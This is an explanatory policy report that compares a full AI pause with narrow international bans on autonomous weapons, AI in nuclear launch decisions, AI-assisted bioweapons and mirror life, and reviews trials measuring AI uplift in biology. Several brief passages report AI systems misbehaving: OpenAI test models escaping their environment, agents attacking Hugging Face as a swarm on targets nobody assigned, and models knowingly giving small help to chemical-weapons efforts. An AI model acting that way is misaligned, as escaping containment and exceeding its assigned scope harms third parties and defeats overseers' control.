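# International Bans on Autonomous Weapons and on Dangerous Uses of AI in Biotechnology as Partial Alternatives to an AI Pause

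## What a full pause asks for and what a narrow ban asks for

Proposals to restrain AI by international agreement are of two broad kinds. A full pause halts or enforces a slowdown in the development of the most capable general AI systems, whatever their use. A narrow ban prohibits or strictly regulates a specified use, system or activity and leaves other AI development unrestricted. Candidates for a narrow ban include weapons that choose their own targets and AI tools that could help someone make a biological weapon.

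A pause would apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their day, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. To train one, a company runs enormous quantities of data through thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who wants to slow this work can therefore count the chips, and the most detailed pause proposal depends on that.

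### Proposals to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers would use the time to agree on safety protocols and independent oversight. The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of computing capacity and legal liability for harm that AI causes. The companies carried on training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that he still thinks the idea was premature. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so nobody would have had a good use for the extra months.

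In October 2025, the same institute released a shorter and more demanding statement, which over 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no set end date and would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it.

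That left open how anyone would enforce such a thing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied a draft treaty. They doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence before building it, and they are prepared to postpone it for decades.

Scher and colleagues set their limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. States would forbid any new run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and supervision, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because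 nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

A limit of this kind works only if inspectors can find the chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips through intelligence work, supply-chain records, power-consumption data and challenge inspections, and would track new chips as factories produce them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a data-centre chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could report what a chip was doing. States would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. The coalition would offer countries that held out security and access to computing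 infrastructure, and could impose economic sanctions if they still refused to join.

A full pause needs all these measures because a partial halt would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They acknowledge that under a full pause the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear real costs. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

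### From pausing to pacing

During 2026 much of the argument moved from stopping AI development to slowing it. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. They expected AI systems to take over much of the work of AI research, and feared that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown, as the blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s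 biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that test models had escaped their environment and broken into another company's systems.

Others wanted stronger action, and sooner. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to pause development outright; thezvi reprints the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

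In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that powerful AI takes little more than the right combination of data and raw computation, so if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would keep going. Nobody could talk them out of it, he thought, because the economic and military rewards are too great and the means of enforcement too weak. He preferred to deny those states advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give the democracies a few years' lead that they could use to build AI more carefully.

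By September Amodei was writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, working as a swarm on targets that nobody had assigned them. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

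Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* notes that he raised the idea of a global pause only briefly and thought agreement on it unlikely. He also kept his conditions on China, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists as continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. He no longer claimed that slowing was untenable, but in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It also proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself.

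In his January argument, Amodei held that no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists, yet he also praised export controls on chips as simple and mostly effective. The later essays have the same difficulty. Export controls depend on frontier AI needing scarce and traceable hardware, and Scher and colleagues build their whole treaty on the same fact. Amodei's two positions can be reconciled, because keeping chips out of a country is easier than watching what its engineers do with the chips they already have. But the disagreement is then about inspection and political will, and much less about whether there is anything to inspect.

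Pacing is hard to classify as either a full pause or a narrow ban. A speed limit that governments enforce on every frontier developer belongs with the full pause, because it restrains general capability regardless of use. A voluntary standard among companies is neither a pause nor a ban. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting danger thresholds for automated AI research and pushing any company that crosses one to move resources away from the riskiest research. This proposal is closer to the border between the two categories, because it limits a specific activity, as a narrow ban does, but that activity produces better general models.

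### What makes a ban narrow

The table compares a narrow ban with a full pause on the four features that define a narrow ban: what it prohibits, whom it binds, what it still allows, and what inspectors would have to monitor. The draft by Scher and colleagues serves as the model of a full pause.

| Feature | Full pause | Narrow ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Training above a computation limit, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A specified use, system or activity, such as a class of weapon |
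| Whom it binds | Every country, and every organisation able to train a large model | The states that join and, through their laws, the armies, companies or laboratories concerned |
| What it leaves free | Existing models and small training runs | All other AI development, including larger general models |
| What inspectors would monitor | AI chips, data centres and AI research | The weapons, biological tools or orders that the agreement covers |

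An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a human approving each attack. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the weapon is, so a fairly simple one can meet it. The features in the table matter here because two people can both favour a "ban" and mean quite different things. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would forbid governments to use fully autonomous weapons at home, including in law enforcement, but sees a legitimate case for using them against a foreign invader. That ban would not cover the battlefield use that an arms-control treaty would normally address.

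Diplomats discuss such a treaty mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which has 128 states parties. The CCW restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts discusses rules for autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others support.

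It is harder to define what to ban in biology. Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological molecules or genomes. Scientists want these models for medicine and basic research, but the same abilities could help someone cause an epidemic, which makes the models dual-use. A treaty can outlaw a type of weapon with little loss to civilian life, but a ban on all biological AI models would also end their use in medicine. Rules in biology therefore tend to target particular purposes, unusually dangerous abilities, or steps toward making a biological agent.

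The main treaty in this field is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection body. The prohibition depends on purpose, so research for medicine or protection remains lawful. A state that used AI to develop a biological weapon would already be in breach of the BWC, so a new agreement that only repeated the prohibition and mentioned AI would add little in law. To be worth negotiating, it would have to add something the BWC lacks, such as controls on models and materials, duties to stop private groups, or a way to check compliance.

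### Why some people look for a partial route

thezvi counts three standard objections to a pause: coordination is too hard, the benefits of AI are too great to give up, and AI will not become powerful enough to need one. A narrow ban eases the first two, since fewer people have to cooperate and most of the benefits continue. It can also survive the third. Somebody who expects AI progress to fizzle out may still object to a machine deciding whom to shoot.

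The plainest difference between a full pause and a narrower measure is how much each would burden AI developers. Under the draft treaty, every developer of large models would lose its next product. Synthesis screening is a narrower measure that involves checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before shipment. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends it for US–China talks partly because the burden falls on the firms that make DNA and hardly at all on AI developers.

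A narrow ban would also require rivals to give up less. A pause freezes a race in which one side is ahead, so the side behind has reason to refuse. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Amodei wants pacing that preserves the democracies' lead, and it is hard to see how one agreement could satisfy both. ChinaTalk argues for screening on the grounds that neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with an AI model, similarly argues that diplomacy between the two governments should address dangers to which both are vulnerable, including biological catastrophe, and leave the wider competition alone.

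The advantage of a narrow ban is less clear when it comes to monitoring. A pause certainly needs more monitoring, with inspectors at every large cluster of chips on earth. But those clusters are expensive and easy to spot, while some of the conduct that a narrow ban would forbid is inexpensive and easy to hide. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post about Amodei's hopes for an agreement with China, argues heatedly and with little evidence that a nuclear test is easy to detect, whereas a weapons project that uses AI can stay hidden until its product appears. This objection is strong against a promise not to use AI for a given purpose, but much weaker against screening, because inspectors could examine a company's procedures and send it test orders. A narrow ban isn't always easy to verify, so negotiators have to establish that case by case.

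### Substitute, first step or complement

People who support the same narrow ban may expect different things of it. Some regard it as a substitute for a pause. States would prohibit the worst uses, and general development would continue. Amodei's advice in January to "intervene as surgically as possible", with limited rules until the evidence supports stronger ones, fits this view. A substitute needs the strongest justification, because it has to cover the dangers that led others to want a pause. Scher and colleagues worry most about AI escaping human control altogether, and a ban on particular human uses does not obviously address that.

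Others see a narrow ban as a first step that they hope would make a larger agreement easier. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Amodei hoped that the two leaders might agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. In remarks quoted by A Plebe's Site, he described a speed limit on AI progress as the longer-term aim, but a very difficult one because of the military incentives. Some of what governments would gain from a narrow ban carries over to a larger agreement, such as working contacts between officials and practice in reporting incidents, but the technical expertise may not. Learning to audit DNA suppliers doesn't teach inspectors how to inspect data centres, so a ban meant as a first step should include some mechanism, or at least a review clause, that a later agreement on computation could use.

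A narrow ban would be a useful complement to a pause, because a pause could still allow dangerous uses of small or existing models. The pause that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing AI models and would require no approval for training runs below 10²² operations. A specialised model that recognises vehicles from the air or predicts the shape of a protein can be far smaller than a frontier model. States could therefore observe a strict halt on frontier training and still field autonomous weapons, and a laboratory could still misuse a biological model already on its computers.

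## Which AI applications have been proposed for prohibition

Negotiators of a narrow ban first have to decide what it should prohibit. Since 2021 the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General, several groups of scientists and the head of an AI company have suggested candidates, and the United States and China have made a joint promise about one of them. Some of the proposals look alike but would prohibit different things. For example, a ban on weapons that lack human control would cover different weapons from a ban on those that seek out people. A ban on using AI to make a biological weapon would not restrict the AI models themselves.

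| Candidate | Proposer and date | What the ban would cover | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All autonomous weapons without human control | UN Secretary-General António Guterres, 2023, repeated in 2025 and 2026 | Lethal weapons that operate without human control | No treaty; Guterres is still asking states to negotiate one |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | International Committee of the Red Cross, 2021 | Weapons that attack humans, and weapons with unpredictable effects | No treaty; states discuss it in the CCW |
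| AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | United States and China, November 2024 | Any decision to use nuclear weapons that escapes human control | Political statement without legal force |
| Use of AI to make biological weapons | Amodei, September 2026 | The use of any AI system for this purpose | Proposal only; the BWC already prohibits the weapons |
| AI models with dangerous biological capabilities | Chinese and Western scientists, March 2024 | AI systems that substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction | No international rule |
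| Creation of mirror life | 38 scientists writing in *Science*, December 2024 | Mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms | Voluntary restraint; no dedicated treaty |

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It would prohibit lethal weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. He repeated the request to the Security Council in September 2025 (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). On 24 November 2026 he was still calling for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument (Deeb, *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, 2026). The five weeks then left in the year were too few to write a treaty, so his deadline has in effect lapsed.

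How much his ban would cover depends on what counts as human control. Some tanks carry a system that detects an incoming rocket and shoots it down in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve the shot. The ban would outlaw that system if control means approving each attack, but not if a commander exercises control by deciding where and when to switch it on.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, instead recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limiting all others. This would allow the tank's defences, which fire at rockets, but ban a drone that searches a field for soldiers, however carefully its commander had chosen the field.

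Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022. In 2025, according to the United Nations account of the meeting, Guterres insisted to the Security Council that humans must make any decision on nuclear use for as long as the weapons exist.

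The Lima statement has no legal force and provides no means of verification, and Russia did not join it. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons itself. It does not rule out the ways AI can influence that decision much earlier, such as by interpreting satellite data or ranking the options for a president who has minutes to choose.

### Biological weapons, biological models and mirror life

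The best-known biological proposal came from Amodei, who asked the UN Security Council by video on 23 September 2026 to back a ban on AI bioweapons. France had convened the meeting, which was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two main dangers Amodei named were that people could misuse AI models, for example to build biological weapons, and that developers could lose control of the models.

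He then made three suggestions, which dpa-AFX (2026) sets out most clearly:

1. The Council could begin with narrow agreements acceptable to all member states. His example was a prohibition on making biological weapons with the help of AI.
2. It could work to build evaluation systems that keep pace with AI development.
3. It could set shared international standards for how developers test their models, covering both misuse and loss of control.

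Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds a request for international mechanisms to report serious safety incidents.

Of these, only the ban on using AI to make biological weapons is narrow. It addresses misuse but not loss of control, the other danger Amodei had just described. Evaluation systems and testing standards would apply to general models regardless of their use, and governments would need both to limit the speed of AI development. Stanciuc reports that Amodei asked the Council to start with narrow agreements and repeated his call to pace AI in the same speech. He was therefore offering the biological ban as a first step rather than a substitute for wider restraint.

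For states, such a ban would largely repeat the BWC. It would also add little against private groups, since Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 already requires every state to prohibit them from making biological weapons. A terrorist who used a chatbot to help make one would be committing a crime in any country that has implemented the resolution. Three weeks before Amodei spoke, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) described calls for an international agreement of this kind as "disconnected from reality".

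A joint declaration that existing law covers AI-assisted work could serve a modest aim. It would require almost nothing of governments, and they could use it to open talks on incident reports or model testing, but it would not stop anybody by itself. In the replies that news agencies reported from the meeting, governments discussed AI regulation in general and hardly mentioned biology. Britain and France wanted international rules, China's ambassador asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, and the United States opposed any new global governance structure.

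Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's independent panel on AI, told the Council that the AI race "is not a law of nature" and that companies had chosen it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He was questioning a common reason for settling for narrow agreements, the expectation that competition between companies and countries will defeat anything broader. He urged governments to establish binding international frameworks.

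Other proposals concern what AI models can do. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross this line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

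Most proposals for specialised biological AI models stop short of prohibition. *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments require developers to evaluate the most advanced biological models for pandemic-scale risks. An American executive order of October 2023 was a partial step towards this, requiring companies to report to the government on models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

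Unlike the other proposed targets for prohibition, mirror life is not an application of AI. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses the same form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

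In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al.) that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The scientists asked funders not to support work on creating mirror organisms, but did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Mirror life comes up in discussions of AI because better design tools could speed up its creation, but a ban would apply whether or not anyone used AI.

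### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Most of these proposals come from people concerned with a single danger. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urged governments to address several at once. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, led the campaign and launched it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed initially, and more than 300 have now signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories include employees of companies that the rules would bind, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation.

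The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line here is a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The campaign did not endorse specific red lines and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but it offered examples, several of which match candidates in the table. One would prohibit governments from delegating nuclear launch authority, or critical decisions in nuclear command and control, to AI systems. Another would prohibit deploying weapons to kill humans without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. A third would prohibit deploying AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, much as the scientists in Beijing had proposed. Other examples concern mass surveillance, AI systems that pose as people, and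 the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They also cite precedents, but these are weaker than they appear. They describe the nuclear rule as a principle on which the United States and China agree, but the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the rest of command and control. They also note that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, have adopted the rule on surveillance, but the states did so in a non-binding recommendation.

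Leaving the red lines undefined probably made it easier for people with different priorities to sign. It also postponed the hardest work, defining them, and a government can't decide on a prohibition until it knows what the prohibition covers.

Governments have talked a good deal since then, but with weeks of 2026 remaining they have adopted no agreement of the kind the signatories wanted. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the first Global Dialogue on AI, where all 193 UN member states met companies and scientists in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had arranged that meeting before the campaign began, so it did not result from the campaign. The next session takes place in May 2027, five months after the campaign's deadline. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that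 Britain intends to pursue a single set of global safety standards when it takes over the G20 presidency next year.

### Purpose, capability and physical activity

The campaign sorts its examples into limits on how people use AI and limits on what AI systems do. Anyone drafting an agreement on AI in biology needs a finer distinction between bans on purposes, bans on capabilities and bans on physical activities, because the choice determines who has to obey the ban and what would prove a breach.

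The ban that Amodei suggested would apply to the purpose for which someone uses an AI model. A terrorist who asks a general model for help with a biological weapon would break it, but a scientist who asks similar questions while developing a vaccine would not. The great attraction of such a ban is that it does not restrict honest users. However, investigators have to prove intent, and they often discover it late, from an informer or after an attack. Proving a state's intent can be harder still, because a government can present much weapons research as defensive.

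A ban on a capability would apply earlier, and to the developer, who would break it by releasing a model able to give that help, even if no terrorist ever asked for it. Enforcement would not require proof of intent, but someone would have to measure what the model can do and decide how much help is too much. Governments could not enforce such a rule without the evaluation systems that Amodei requested. According to Borenstein and Peltz, he also asked countries to work out how to verify what models can do.

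A capability ban would also hurt honest users, because they would lose the same abilities as the terrorist. It would be especially hard on developers of open models, which anyone can download, because nobody can recall a model after publication. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, told the Council that the biggest risk is powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries. He called open-source models important tools for correcting the imbalance. His argument points to a drawback that a purpose ban avoids, though it doesn't prove that every model is safe to publish.

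States could ban physical activities, such as creating a mirror bacterium or shipping custom DNA without checking the order, whether or not AI was involved. Inspectors could look for the materials, equipment and trained staff that laboratory work needs. But such a ban would leave people free to do all the design work on a computer, and if someone broke the ban, the dangerous organism might already exist when inspectors arrived.

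Weapons rules are hard to place in these categories. An autonomous weapon is a physical object, but under Guterres's proposal its legality depends on how soldiers operate it. A drone could become unlawful if a software update let it strike without an operator's approval. The nuclear commitment concerns a government's internal procedures, so inspectors would have no object to examine.

Negotiators can also combine the types. The BWC already bans the purpose, and states could add rules on models or laboratory work to make that ban easier to enforce.

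### Testing the candidates

Five questions help decide which proposed prohibitions are worth negotiating: how severe the harm is, how soon it could occur, whether people can distinguish what is prohibited from what is permitted, how much military or economic value a state would give up, and whether a treaty already covers the matter.

In the table, "strong" means that the answer favours a new ban, and "weak" means that it counts against one. A candidate is therefore rated "strong" on value if states would give up little. The ratings are rough judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a single weak answer can defeat a proposal.

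| Candidate | Severity | Nearness | Easy to tell apart | Little value given up | Gap in existing treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All autonomous weapons without human control | Medium | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Medium | Strong | Medium | Medium | Strong |
| AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Strong | Weak | Medium | Strong | Strong |
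| Use of AI to make biological weapons | Strong | Medium | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| AI models with dangerous biological capabilities | Strong | Medium | Medium | Weak | Strong |
| Creation of mirror life | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Medium |

Autonomous weapons are the nearest danger. Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology, told the reporters Borenstein and Peltz that in August a Russian drone had chosen its own target and killed three Ukrainians. The reporters say only that the drone was "seemingly" using AI, and in September Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, described machines deciding events on the battlefield as still to come. Even if the drone did not choose its own target, armies are close to having weapons that do. The harm rates only "medium" because a single autonomous weapon kills far fewer people than a nuclear exchange or an epidemic could, although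 large numbers of cheap ones might change that.

Armies would give up a lot under a ban on all such weapons, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that picks its own targets can keep working without one. Armies would give up less under the Red Cross version, since they could keep autonomous systems that attack missiles or vehicles. This version is also somewhat easier to apply, because a reviewer can check what kinds of target a weapon recognises. However, an engineer can change that with new software, so the rating is no better than "medium". The general laws of war already apply to both groups of weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomy.

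Governments would give up very little by banning AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, because few leaders want to hand that authority to a machine. However, a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they respond might see some value in automatic retaliation. The ban is clear in principle, but when a president merely approves what a computer recommends, it is less clear whether AI has made the decision.

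The two biological candidates that involve AI are a ban on using it to make biological weapons and restrictions on capable models. States would lose nothing by accepting the ban, but existing law already covers that use, and the forbidden work can look just like medical research. The restrictions would fill a gap in the law, and evaluators can at least test a model, but medicine and industry would lose useful tools, and companies would resist.

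Mirror life passes most of the tests. A mirror bacterium would differ chemically from every natural organism, so no laboratory could mistake one for something permitted. Under a ban, scientists could still study mirror molecules, and no industry depends on making whole organisms. The BWC would cover a mirror organism built as a weapon, but not one created out of curiosity. However, the estimate of harm is theoretical because no mirror organism exists, and Adamala and colleagues thought that creating one was at least a decade away.

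A technology can be easier to ban before it is in use. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them, and a ban on mirror life or automated nuclear launch would also come early. With autonomous weapons, each year of delay means that more armies would have to give up weapons they already rely on.

The two strongest candidates in this comparison, mirror life and nuclear launch, would hardly affect AI developers. Restrictions on models with dangerous biological capabilities would affect them most, but would require giving up a lot. The easier an agreement is to reach, the less it tends to restrain AI development. Negotiators can reasonably begin with an easy case as a first step, but a substitute for a full pause will have to include the restrictions that require giving up more.

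## What the evidence says about the risks

Before a government gives up a weapon or restricts its own biologists, it has to judge how much harm that would prevent. This depends on how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, and how much AI adds to a danger that already existed. Treaties take years to negotiate, so if nobody can undo the harm, as with an epidemic, governments that wait for proof will get their rules too late. A small probability can therefore be enough to start talks, but not to justify every restriction, since people also die when limits on research delay a medicine.

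In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a White House office building to brief officials. According to a commentary from RAND, an American research institute, the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration is weak evidence that chatbots add to the risk, because Casagrande had not tested whether the recipe worked and a trained scientist might have found it without AI.

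He did not measure uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's success at a task above what they achieve with other resources. Measuring it requires a comparison group without the AI. Few kinds of evidence include one, and each kind leaves some questions unanswered.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written test of an AI model | Whether the model answers as well as an expert | Whether a person could act on the answers |
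| Randomised trial | How much a model helps particular people at particular tasks | The effect of newer models, more skilled users or harder tasks |
| Laboratory proof of concept | What a skilled team can do | Whether others could repeat it with a dangerous organism |
| A company's record of misuse | What some of its users attempt | What they intend, and what people do with other companies' models |
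| Battlefield report | Which weapons were present and what they hit | Whether a human approved the attack |
| Expert forecast | What informed people believe | Whether they are right |

### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were scoring higher than biologists on written tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory.

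Researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The test virus cannot reproduce on its own, which made it safe to use. Half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

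The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. With AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily arise by chance, so the result is no real evidence that AI helped or hindered novices in completing the tasks.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one. Yet both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written advice.

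After the trial, the team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model because there were so few successes. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices could manage a task with the internet alone, about 28 would manage it with AI on the central estimate, with an interval from about 15 to about 52. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate. The team estimated an 85.5% probability that AI provides at least some benefit.

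The trial was also too small, given how difficult the tasks proved to be. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

The result does not show whether later models will be safe or whether the 1.4-fold estimate is the start of an upward trend. Some conditions made the work easier than a real attempt. Staff supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, and the virus is generally simpler to build than influenza, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains. Other conditions probably made the study understate what AI can do. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a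 photograph of their work for the model to examine. The models also frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, an error that more specialised tools have since reduced. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The effect was much larger on tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. These findings are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a working experiment requires more than a correct answer.

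It is still unclear how much a better model would change results in the laboratory. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. Good instructions would remove one obstacle that participants in the 2025 trial faced, but would not give them manual skills that come from practice. Only another trial can show how much that matters. METR proposes running one about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

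### Trained users and attempted misuse

People with some training are probably a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. In 2026, for the safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to draw up plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The test covered only written plans, and there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of trained people, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

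Developers have become less confident about what their tests can rule out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance for its current models. It launched one of them, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. The block was a precaution taken under uncertainty and doesn't show that the model could help someone build a weapon.

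A model's willingness to help is separate from its ability. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic reported in February that, in certain tests where they operated a computer, two of its models had knowingly given small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons. The company called the risk in that assessment low but not negligible. However, the assessment mostly covered harm that models might do without malicious instructions, so this rating doesn't show how much they would help a weapons maker.

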